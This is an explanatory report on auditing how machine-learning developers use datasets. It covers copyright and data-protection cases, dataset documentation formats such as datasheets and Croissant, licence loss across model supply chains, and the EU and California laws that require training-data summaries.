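# Auditing how datasets are used in machine learning: accountability, assurance and technical checks

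## What a dataset audit has to establish

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. The developer (the organisation that trains the model and answers for it) assembles a dataset, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) defines data as any digital representation of acts, facts or other information, and a dataset as an organised collection of data for a defined task. BERT, an early language model, was trained on 3.3 billion words, and Chinchilla, a few years later, on more than 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody can read a dataset of that size, and most of the people who wrote the text in it never dealt with the developer.

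Developers make claims about what they trained on to customers, regulators, courts and the people whose work or personal details may be in the data. A dataset audit is a formal examination of the evidence for such claims. Suppose a developer releases a language model, and a publisher suspects that the 10,000 articles on its website were in the training data. The developer says it did not use them. Much of the difficulty of dataset auditing is working out what would have to be true for that denial to be correct.

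### From collection to deployment

*SoK*, a survey of how to govern machine learning (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), divides a model's life into three steps. The developer collects and cleans data, trains and tests a model, then serves it to users and eventually retires it.

Before training, the developer cleans the collected dataset by removing broken pages, duplicates and material that it should not have gathered. The publisher's articles might therefore be in the original download but never reach the training algorithm. The developer might also hold them back to test how well the model handles text it was not trained on, in which case the developer used the articles without training the model on them. The statement "We did not use them" could be true in some of these situations and false in others, so an auditor has to establish which one the developer means.

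The data owner is the person or body that can assert an interest in a dataset, in this case the publisher. A data collector gathers the material, and may be the developer's own staff, a contractor or an outside body that publishes copies of web pages. Chandrasekaran and colleagues separate the model owner, who wants a task done, from the model builder, who designs and trains the model; a company that does both is the "developer" here. (EU law uses the term "provider".) Users send the model queries. A regulator checks compliance or settles disputes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also include the body that writes the rules in this role, though they acknowledge that rule-making and enforcement bodies differ in practice. They add adversaries, who try to disrupt the system, and model the interactions among all these parties as a game. Jernite and colleagues pay more attention to data subjects,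 the people whom the data describes. For example, a person interviewed by the publisher's reporter did not write the article and does not own it, but may have rights over what it says about them.

With this many parties, a dataset can easily end up with nobody who can answer for it. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, call this the "problem of many hands", a phrase they borrow from Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote about the problem in computer systems in the 1990s. Data may come from third parties or "from the wild", and the developer may not know who labelled it.

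### Two senses of owning data

Technical writers on machine learning often use "ownership" to mean a link between a party and a dataset. Chandrasekaran and colleagues define it as the process of associating a party with a component of the system, such as its training data. With that link, an auditor knows whom to ask how the data was assembled, whether anyone cleaned it and whether it represents the people it is supposed to represent. The link confers no rights, which depend instead on an inconsistent body of law.

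Rural Telephone Service, a company in Kansas, published a directory with about 7,700 white-pages listings. Feist Publications wanted the listings for a bigger directory covering 11 service areas, and took them after Rural refused to license them. The US Supreme Court's ruling, *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), records that 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The lower courts found for Rural, but the Supreme Court reversed, according to Stanford's summary of *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* The Court reasoned that facts have no author, so a compilation of facts can be copyrighted only if its selection or arrangement is original, and even then anyone may take the facts out of it. The Court also rejected the "sweat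 of the brow" doctrine, under which some judges had treated the labour of collecting facts as enough for copyright. Rural therefore had no copyright claim, even though it had better proof of copying than most data owners could hope for.

Other laws bear on the same directory:

- The EU has a separate database right, which EUR-Lex's *Legal protection*, the official summary of the directive, describes as covering substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. Sweat can count there.
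- Data protection law gives rights to the subscribers, who compiled nothing. In the EU a directory publisher needs their consent, and they can withdraw it.
- Contract can restrict what copyright leaves free. A US appeals court once enforced the licence on a CD-ROM of listings from more than 3,000 directories, while assuming that copyright did not cover the database. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, though.
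- Trade secret law protects data that the holder keeps confidential. As Scassa notes in *Data Ownership* (2018), hacking or a leak can expose such data, and secrecy is no use for a directory that a company gives away.

None of this creates a general property right in facts. Even the ownership of personal information is unsettled. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that Canada leans towards giving people access to it without ownership, while some in the EU have argued for a right of ownership.

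The publisher is better placed than Rural because its articles contain original expression. A closer comparison is *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. ROSS had trained a legal search tool on about 25,000 question-and-answer memos, which its contractors wrote with the help of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions. The court held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection and that ROSS's use of them to build a direct competitor was not fair use. It affirmed a judgment covering 2,243 headnotes. Anyone may still use the facts reported in the publisher's articles, so a model's ability to state those facts is not evidence of wrongdoing.

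Feist's copying was plain from the listings, and ROSS did not contest the copying on appeal, so both courts could address the question of rights directly. In the publisher's case, the dispute is over whether copying took place.

### Accountability, attribution, audit and assurance

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because it separates being held to account from handing out information. A developer that posts a description of its training data but takes no questions about it is transparent but not accountable under this definition.

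Hutchinson and colleagues apply the same structure to datasets. They call the information that the actor provides "accounts", and they want developers to keep accounts before, during and after collection: a requirements specification, a design document, a diary of the work, a testing report and a maintenance plan. The forum then deliberates on the accounts, asks for more, and imposes consequences. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use "accountability" more narrowly, to mean establishing which parties bear responsibility, and they hardly mention a forum. The forum matters a good deal to the publisher, because knowing who is responsible is of little use if nobody can enforce that responsibility.

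Attribution is a narrower term, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues use for identifying who is responsible for a particular failure. If the articles are in the training data, attribution means finding out whether the developer's own software fetched them or a supplier included them in a larger purchase.

The survey starts from Bishop's security textbook definition of an audit, a formal examination to determine a chain of events and actors, and extends it to checking whether a model has the properties its owner claims. An audit is internal if the developer carries it out and external if an independent party does. The survey then treats internal auditors as people who can read code and logs, and external auditors as people who can only query the model. This conflates independence, which concerns who examines, with access, which concerns what they can see. A regulator with a legal right to inspect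 files has both, and the survey itself at one point describes regulators with inside access during an "internal" audit. The distinction matters because each arrangement fails differently. A developer that audits itself has poor incentives, and the survey warns of fake fairness reports, whereas an independent auditor limited to queries may be unable to find out much.

Assurance is confidence based on evidence. Bishop contrasts it with trust, which may have no particular basis. In 2021, Chandrasekaran and colleagues knew of no work that gave formal guarantees of dataset properties such as freedom from poisoned examples or fair representation of subgroups. They pointed to documentation as the alternative, such as the standard questionnaires called datasheets.

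Accountability can exist without assurance, as a second directory case shows. A Belgian telephone subscriber asked Proximus, a telecoms company, to keep his details out of its directories and everyone else's. Proximus changed his status accordingly. Then his own operator, Telenet, sent a routine update that did not mark the details as confidential. Proximus's systems processed it automatically, and his details were listed again (Court of Justice of the EU press release, *The controller of personal data is required to take reasonable steps*, 2022). He complained to the Belgian data protection authority, which ordered Proximus to remedy the problem and fined it €20,000. *Withdrawal of consent*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists the accountability article of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, among the provisions the authority relied on.

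The Proximus case has all of Bovens's elements, because the company had to explain itself to a body that could question, judge and fine it, even though it later appealed. But the subscriber never had assurance. When Proximus changed his status, he had no evidence that the removal would survive the next update, and it did not. The same can easily happen with a developer. A regulator may be able to question and fine it over the publisher's articles while the publisher has only the developer's word that the articles are not in the dataset.

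### The five claims

An auditor can be asked to check five different things about a training dataset.

| Claim | What the developer asserts | The publisher's 10,000 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Where the data came from | The developer says that all its news text came from a public web archive and none from the publisher's site. |
| Permission | That it had the right to use the data | The developer says that the archive's licence allows commercial training. |
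| Content | What the dataset contains | The developer says that none of the articles is in the dataset it has shown the auditor. |
| Completeness | That it used nothing else | The developer says that this dataset is everything it trained on. |
| Deletion | That certain data is gone | The developer says that it has erased some articles a contractor downloaded by mistake, and that no current model reflects them. |

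To verify the denial "we did not use them", an auditor has to establish two of these claims. Let $T$ be the data the developer trained on, $S$ the dataset it shows the auditor, and $P$ the publisher's articles, including copies. The developer asserts that $P \cap T = \emptyset$, meaning that none of the articles are in the training data. The auditor can establish the content claim, $P \cap S = \emptyset$, by searching $S$. This settles the denial only if $T \subseteq S$, meaning that $S$ includes all the training data. That is the completeness claim, and the auditor cannot establish it by searching $S$.

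A developer's claim about where its data came from can be honest but misleading. If other websites had reposted the articles and the archive had copied those websites, the developer would have trained on the publisher's text without ever visiting the publisher's site. The archive's permission may also not be enough, because an archive cannot license rights it does not hold. Even an auditor who knows exactly what is in a dataset and where it came from may need a lawyer to say whether the developer was entitled to use it.

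Deleted data can return from a supplier, as the Proximus case suggests. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that digital copies are so easy to make that nobody can delete them all once the holder has shared a dataset. Deleting the files also doesn't change a model that has already learned from them.

Hutchinson and colleagues borrow a rule from structural engineering and advise treating datasets as "guilty until proven innocent" when evidence is missing. That is sound advice for an engineer deciding whether to rely on a dataset. In a lawsuit, the burden of proof would usually be reversed and fall on the publisher, which has the least access to the evidence.

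### Why the finished model does not settle the question

An obvious shortcut would be to examine the model. The trouble is in how training works. A model's weights are the numbers that fix its behaviour. The algorithm draws a small random batch of examples from the dataset, measures the model's error on it (the loss, $\mathcal{L}$), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

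$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\Big|_{w_t,\, x_t}$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $x_t$ for the batch, and $\eta$ for a setting that controls the size of the shift. With $\eta$ fixed, $N$ such steps add up to

$$w_N = w_0 - \eta \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\Big|_{w_t,\, x_t}$$

An auditor who receives the finished model receives $w_N$, the total of a very long sum. The auditor cannot recover the individual terms from that total, and the model contains no list of sources. The auditor also cannot work out what one of the publisher's articles would have contributed, because each contribution depends on the weights at the moment the article came up, and the finished model does not include those earlier weights.

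Models retain some training text in recognisable form. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite research in which models memorised sensitive strings such as credit card numbers and could leak them when completing a sentence. If the developer's model reproduces long passages from the publisher's articles word for word, that is strong evidence that it was trained on those passages, although they may have come from a copy on another site. Because models memorise only part of their training data, a model that reproduces none of the articles may still have been trained on all 10,000. Membership inference, a family of statistical tests for whether a given item was in the training data, is meant to detect less obvious traces, but according to the survey it produces many false positives.

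Information from the training run about which batches the algorithm drew, in what order, and how the weights changed would answer the publisher. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that a model should never be separated from its logs, but they also explain why good logs are difficult to produce. Storage is finite, the randomness in training is hard to record precisely, and the logs may contain sensitive data that the developer must remove before an auditor sees them. Even with a full set of logs, the publisher would still be relying on the developer, who writes them.

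## Records of where data came from and what its licence allows

A dataset record is a document that describes a dataset without reproducing it, and it takes much less work to produce than a complete training log. The people who assembled the dataset normally write the record from memory and from whatever code, contracts and emails they kept. Its main readers are other people deciding whether to use the dataset, but a regulator or a data owner may read it too.

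### Datasheets

The best-known kind of record is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. They want the dataset's creators to read all the questions before collecting anything and to answer them as the work proceeds. The questions fall into seven groups:

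| Group | What the creators describe | What the publisher could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, for whom, and who paid | Which company commissioned the collection |
| Composition | What the items are, how many there are, and whether any are confidential or personal | Whether the dataset includes news articles |
| Collection process | How, when and by whom; whether the people concerned knew and consented | Whether a crawler visited the publisher's site or a supplier delivered the text |
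| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they removed or changed, and whether they kept the raw data | Whether an unfiltered copy still exists |
| Uses | Past uses, possible uses and uses to avoid | Which other systems may have learned from the articles |
| Distribution | Who will receive the dataset, under what licence, and what restrictions third parties have imposed | Whether the developer knew of the publisher's terms |
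| Maintenance | Who hosts the dataset, how to reach them, and how they correct or delete items | Whom to ask for removal |

Gebru and colleagues tried the questions on product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections in the final version. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with questions about relevant facts. An auditor can therefore expect a datasheet to contain facts relevant to whether the developer had permission, but not a statement that it did.

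Hutchinson and colleagues ask developers to keep five documents for a dataset, each with a designated owner. The requirements specification explains why the data is needed and how it is meant to be used. The design document sets out how the team will meet those requirements, what alternatives it considered, and whether an existing dataset would do. The implementation diary gives the reasons for decisions during collection. The testing report covers whether the dataset meets its requirements and what harm it might do, and the maintenance plan covers errors and out-of-date material.

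The diary would help the publisher most. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest keeping it in an issue-tracking system, which would block each decision until someone justified it. If an engineer added a news archive to the dataset, the system would hold a dated explanation, probably written before anyone expected a dispute. That explanation is better evidence than a datasheet that the legal department completes after the publisher has complained. Keeping the diary also takes much more work, and Hutchinson and colleagues expect teams to want to "jump in" and start collecting data before they have finished the requirements.

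### Records that software can read

A developer may combine hundreds of datasets, and few people will read a datasheet for each one. Several organisations have therefore defined records with fixed fields that software can search and compare.

Croissant is a metadata format from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. Version 1.1, released on 29 January 2026, requires a dataset's name, description, creator, publication date, web page, files and licence. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) also recommends a standard vocabulary for provenance. Metadata authors can use it to link a dataset to the data it came from, the process that produced it and the people or software responsible, down to a separate entry for each label. They can also give each file a checksum, a short string computed from the file's contents that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters the file.

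Here is a shortened Croissant record that the developer in the publisher's case might write for its news text. The right-hand column is not part of the format.

| Croissant field | The developer's entry | What an auditor would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| name, version | News Text, 2.0.0 | The developer's list of dataset versions |
| creator | The developer's data team | Staff records or interviews |
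| datePublished | 3 March 2026 | A dated copy from outside the company |
| license | CC BY 4.0 (commercial use allowed, with credit) | Evidence that whoever granted the licence held the rights |
| distribution, sha256 | One archive file and its checksum | The file itself |
| prov:wasDerivedFrom | A public web archive | The archive's index of the pages it copied |
| prov:wasGeneratedBy | "Selected news pages, removed duplicates", finished 10 January 2026 | The selection code and its output |

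Every entry could be accurate while reposted copies of the publisher's articles sat in the file. The checksum lets the auditor confirm that the file is the one the record describes. But it is no evidence that the developer trained on that file, or only on that file. (A later section covers cryptographic commitments, which put checksums to stronger use.)

MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets now carry Croissant metadata and that large repositories, including Hugging Face and Kaggle, embed it. The figure doesn't measure how many of these datasets have a well-researched origin, because a repository can generate a Croissant record from whatever description the uploader supplied. MLCommons also expects software agents to use the format to check automatically whether a licence or consent condition permits a proposed use, but the agents can't tell whether the recorded condition is correct.

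The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, designed its *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) for businesses that buy and exchange data. The standards proposed metadata on source, legal rights, privacy, date, data type, method of generation, intended use and lineage (what has happened to the data since), along with a unique identifier for each dataset's metadata. Nineteen members, including Walmart, Pfizer and Mastercard, wrote version 1.0.0, which the Alliance published in July 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The likely reader is someone like the IBM staff who clear new datasets before the company's teams may use them. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) discusses this process.

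The standards organisation OASIS then announced a committee to turn the Alliance's work into a formal technical standard (OASIS, 2025). The committee's draft is dated 7 May 2026, and the public had until 12 June to comment on it (OASIS, *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026). A separate international standard on data provenance had reached its final draft by July 2026 (DIN catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC FDIS 5181*, 2026).

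The US standards agency, NIST, is working on a template for public documentation of datasets and models. The July 2026 draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), has seven main fields for a dataset, and only the identifying details are compulsory. A stricter default profile also requires an entry on composition and provenance, and requires the licence if outsiders can obtain the dataset under specific terms. Even in that profile, the list of sources is only recommended, and the chain of custody is optional. Under the draft, a developer with too many sources to list should describe the kinds of source and how a source would have come to be included, for example through a web crawl. "We crawled public news sites" would probably be enough, and the publisher could not tell from it whether its 10,000 articles were included.

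The NIST standard would be voluntary. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 for the next revision, which may be the final one. It plans to then submit the text to the US committee that contributes to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, where other members can change it.

### How developers record permission

A licence states what a rights holder allows other people to do with the material. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sorted dataset licences by whether they limit use to academic or non-commercial purposes, require users to credit the source, and require users to release anything derived from the data under the same terms. A good record should also specify what the licence covers, because many datasets are stored in the same online folder as the code that processes them, and a licence for the code may not extend to the data.

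Terms of service, the conditions a website or online service sets for its users, can restrict training even when no licence is involved. Mahari and colleagues give the example of WizardCoder, a model released for commercial use although its training data included outputs from OpenAI's models, whose terms appeared to prohibit that. A developer that relies on a service's terms should keep a dated copy, because the service can change them at any time.

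Website operators can also use a text file called robots.txt to ask named crawlers to stay away from some or all of a site. Compliance is voluntary, and a crawler can evade a block by using another name. The file also covers only the site it is on. If a publisher blocks a developer's crawler but another site reposts the articles, that site's robots.txt may allow the crawler to collect them. Operators can put similar signals in a page's code or in the information a server sends with the page. In the EU, these signals can have legal force, because copyright law there lets rights holders opt out of text and data mining by machine-readable means.

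The Data Provenance Initiative, the group of researchers and lawyers behind the licence audit, later examined such signals for about 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. Its 2024 study, *Consent in Crisis*, found that restrictions in robots.txt had spread quickly within a year. By 2024 they covered at least 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and at least 28% of its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4 and were often inconsistent with robots.txt.

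Two developers that crawled the same page two years apart may therefore have found different instructions. To show that it respected those instructions, a developer would need to store the robots.txt file and the terms as they stood on the day of the crawl. Croissant has an optional field for the time a crawl ended, and NIST's draft also makes collection dates optional.

### How a licence gets lost

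Suppose the publisher lets a university share 2,000 of its articles for non-commercial research, provided that users credit the publisher. The university releases them as a dataset and puts these terms in the description. A volunteer later merges that dataset with three others, which carry the MIT licence, a software licence that allows almost any use. The volunteer uploads the collection to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, and labels it "MIT" because that is correct for most of the files. A developer searching for data for commercial use finds the collection and trains a model on it.

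The volunteer had no power to waive the publisher's terms, so the label gives the developer fewer rights than it appears to. Mahari and colleagues handle a dataset with several licences by applying the strictest condition of each type. Under that rule, the merged collection is for non-commercial use only and users must credit the publisher. But the developer can only apply the rule if it knows the licence of every component, and that information was lost in the merge.

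Mahari and colleagues checked the licences of 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a language model, for example to follow instructions). Annotators gathered every licence reported on GitHub, Hugging Face and other sites, then looked for one that the dataset's own authors had attached to the data. On the hosting sites, more than 70% of the licences were unspecified. When Hugging Face did list a licence, it was in a different use category from the one the dataset's authors had chosen 66% of the time, and it was often more permissive.

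The annotators' search cut the share of unspecified licences to 30%, so in many cases the dataset authors had stated their terms but these had not been passed on with the data. The audit is also limited because it treated the authors' own licences as correct, although authors may have built their datasets from material they did not own. Another limit is that it covered fine-tuning data, which is small and curated compared with the web text that makes up most of a language model's training data.

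Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced datasets into models and then into software. They started with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, kept those with at least one "like", and added the models from which these were derived. Only 39,942 (about 26%) of the resulting 152,246 models had a training dataset that could be identified from their own description or an ancestor's. An auditor using these listings couldn't check the training data licences for the rest.

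Next, they looked at chains in which the dataset, the model and the software all carried one of three permissive licences. These licences allow almost any use, but require anyone who redistributes the material to include the licence text and the copyright notice. Of 1,015 datasets, 96.5% did not contain the licence text. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the models trained on datasets that had both, only 27.59% kept the notice.

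Jewitt and colleagues argue that a licence label without the licence text and copyright notice may leave later users without a valid licence. That risk is probably small when the person who applied the label owns the data, since an owner who publicly labels a dataset "MIT" presumably means to allow its use. The risk is much greater when the label comes from someone who doesn't own the data, like the volunteer, because the developer has no notice to lead them back to the publisher. Better practice is possible, since 74.2% of the software projects in the same chains included both the text and the notice.

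Models lose their licence information in a similar way. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) examined 908,449 models with a recorded link to a parent or descendant and flagged 50.6% for missing or unknown licence information. In some groups, including Google's Gemma family, half of the models lost their licence information the first time somebody adapted the original. Some developers also took models based on Llama 3, which has restrictive terms, and relabelled them with the permissive Apache-2.0 licence.

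Automated tools can catch some of these errors. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), which covered 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, introduced a rule-based program that detects conflicting licences and recommends compliant ones. But such tools depend on declared licences, which are often missing. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) found conflicts in 52% of the cases it analysed, and the most common included pairs in which one side had no licence. Software can flag a missing licence, but somebody still has to find out what the owner wanted.

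### What an unverified record is worth

The party whose conduct is in question usually writes the record. Gebru and colleagues state that they do not intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains. A developer can leave out an embarrassing source, and a reader who has only the datasheet will not notice.

Another problem with records written afterwards is that the writer may not know the answers. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapted the questions so that outside experts could document existing machine-translation datasets, but noted that these experts would rarely know much about how the data was collected and preprocessed, the stages that matter most for origin and permission. Gebru and colleagues wrote their two sample datasheets about other people's datasets, which they chose because the creators had already documented them unusually well. Hutchinson and colleagues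 warn that hasty teams sometimes justify their decisions after the fact.

Still, an unverified record can be useful to the publisher. Suppose the developer states in its record that its crawler skipped the publisher's site throughout January 2026. If server logs later show the crawler downloading articles that month, the publisher can point to a specific false statement and demand an explanation. Without the record, the developer could change its story as the evidence came out. In Bovens's terms, the record gives the forum an account to question, but the forum still needs the power to impose consequences.

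A statement about a dataset can be checked against evidence only if it is specific enough to be wrong. "We use publicly available data" is compatible with almost any evidence. It also helps to know who made the statement and when. NIST's default profile requires a version number for the documentation, so that readers can tell when it has changed, but makes the author's name optional. Croissant requires the name of the dataset's creator, who may not have written the documentation, and makes the record's own version number optional.

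The details that make a record useful to the publisher also make it risky for the developer. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can expose an organisation to legal risk, and Mahari and colleagues list copyright scrutiny among the reasons developers disclose less about their sources. NIST's draft advises organisations to leave proprietary information out of public documents. Under a voluntary system, the best records will therefore tend to come from developers with little to hide. A developer that expects to be sued can choose to publish nothing, which the EU's compulsory public summary is meant to prevent for makers of general-purpose models.

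## Laws that require developers to publish training-data summaries

### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. General-purpose models can do many tasks, like the language models behind chatbots. The duty applies to every such model on the EU market, including open-source models. A company that modifies someone else's model heavily enough to count as a provider must name the original model and describe only the data it added.

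Developers must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025. The Commission's stated aim is to help copyright holders, people whose personal data is involved and others enforce their rights.

The template has three parts. In the first, the developer identifies itself and the model, describes the types of content and the languages, and gives the size of the training data in broad ranges. For text, the options are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. BERT and Chinchilla would fall into the same range, although Chinchilla's dataset was hundreds of times larger.

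The second part lists the sources:

| Kind of source | What the developer has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed commercially from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of data (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are already public knowledge; otherwise a general description |
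| Pages collected by its own crawlers | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the months of collection, the kinds of website, and a list of the biggest domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced the data |
| Anything else | A description in words |

In the third part, the developer explains how it respected opt-outs from text and data mining, such as those in robots.txt files, and how it removed illegal content.

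The list of domains is the most detailed item the template requires. The developer ranks the domains by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a large developer trained on pages from 2 million domains, it would list 200,000 of them. Most websites are small, so a publisher with 10,000 articles would probably be on the list. A small company with the same crawl would have to list only 1,000 domains, and the publisher would probably not be among them.

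Developers are supposed to list only domains whose content they used in training, so a publisher that finds its domain on the list has reason to believe the developer used some of its articles, though it can't tell which ones. If the domain is missing, the developer may still have used the publisher's articles, because the site may have fallen below the cut-off or the developer may have collected them from another site that reposted them.

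A bigger gap is that the domain list doesn't cover ready-made collections of web pages, such as the free archive Common Crawl, which the template treats as public datasets. In the running example, the developer says that all its news text came from a public web archive, so it could name and link to the archive without listing any news sites. The publisher could then search the archive for its own pages. But it would not know whether the developer had filtered out its articles, because the developer only has to describe its general approach to selecting parts of a dataset.

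Developers can leave smaller public datasets unnamed. A dataset counts as "large" only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of one type that the developer used. The collection in which a volunteer mislabelled 2,000 of the publisher's articles as "MIT" would probably be too small to need naming.

The European Commission decided against requiring a list of individual works, on the grounds that the Act requires only a summary and that developers have trade secrets to protect. It recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain not listed in the summary, but this is voluntary.

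Still, the template improves on a voluntary datasheet in one way, by requiring the developer to answer yes or no for each kind of source, including a final category for anything not covered elsewhere. A developer that bought a news archive from a data broker and answered "no" under private datasets would have made a false statement. Together, the answers roughly amount to the completeness claim. The template has no question about deletion.

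The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could begin enforcing it on 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and they can leave gaps in the summary if they explain why the information is unavailable or disproportionately hard to retrieve. A developer that keeps training a model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

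Failing to comply can cost a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly. But the Commission's notice rules out checking whether the developer used specific content, so the publisher can't expect the office to look for its articles.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites. According to *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026), companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model must also comply. The law exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and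 national security systems available only to federal bodies.

The summary has to cover twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. how many data points they contain, which can be a range
4. what types of data points they contain
5. whether they include material protected by intellectual property rights or are entirely in the public domain
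6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
11. when it first used the datasets
12. whether it used synthetic (artificially generated) data

AB 2013 doesn't set a penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a state legislative committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely route for enforcement, and that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

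The two laws would help the publisher in different ways:

| The publisher's question | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer crawl our site? | Often answered for large developers, through the domain list | Answered only if the developer chooses to name the site as a source |
| Did it use a public dataset that contains our articles? | The names of large datasets, which the publisher can then search | Depends on how precisely the developer describes its sources |
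| Did it get our articles from a private supplier? | Names only if the dataset is publicly known | Whether it bought or licensed datasets, and their "sources or owners" |
| Did it use copyrighted material? | No general yes-or-no question | Yes or no |
| When did it collect the data? | The months in which its crawlers ran | The collection period and the date of first use |
| Did it train on a particular article? | Not answered | Not answered |

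California's direct question about copyright probably won't help the publisher much. Nearly any developer that trains on a broad collection of web pages will have to answer yes, and that answer doesn't identify anybody's work. The EU's domain list is more useful because the publisher can search it for specific names. California's dates could help if the publisher already has evidence, such as server logs showing when a crawler visited.

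Other legislatures have considered similar duties. In the UK, the House of Lords voted repeatedly in 2025 to make developers disclose the copyrighted works they use. The House of Commons rejected the proposal, and the Data (Use and Access) Act instead required the government to report on the issue. In Canada, rights holders called for compulsory disclosure during a 2023–24 government consultation on copyright and generative AI.

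### What developers have published

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) provide the most detailed assessment of EU summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. In January 2026 they searched for summaries through search engines, model pages, company legal pages and technical reports. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summary from any of them. Several large developers had released updated models since the duty to publish summaries took effect, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

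The search found four summaries, published by Hugging Face for SmolLM3, the Swiss AI Initiative for Apertus, the Polish project SpeakLeash for Bielik, and the company Bria AI for Bria 3.2. Blankvoort and colleagues also graded a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4, because it resembled the template and a reader might mistake it for the required document. Microsoft had released Phi-4 before August 2025, so it had until August 2027 to publish a summary.

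To grade the documents, they split the template into 242 checks, which they call metrics. For example, they check separately for the developer's name and contact details, which share one field in the template. Each metric belongs to one of six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score.

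Assessors score each metric 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if missing or unusable, then weight the score by importance. Specific details about data sources count for more than generic information. The assessors then average the results by dimension, by section of the template and for the whole document, which also receives letter grades. They treat optional fields as compulsory, to reward developers who go beyond the minimum, and skip questions that don't apply.

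| Document | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.90% (A) | 97.14% (A+) |
| Bielik | 88.02% (B+) | 71.11% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | 86.97% (B+) | 94.74% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | 82.50% (B+) | 86.01% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | 33.30% (D) | 24.54% (F) |

The exact percentages deserve some caution. A plain average of the eight section scores for Apertus would give 95.2% for transparency instead of 92.90%, so the weights probably affect the totals in a way the method description omits. One person scored each document and a second checked the scores with them, which is weaker than having two people score independently. But the gap between Phi-4 and the others is far too large for these details to explain. Microsoft's answer to whether public data was used to train the model was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", and its document had no section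 on user data.

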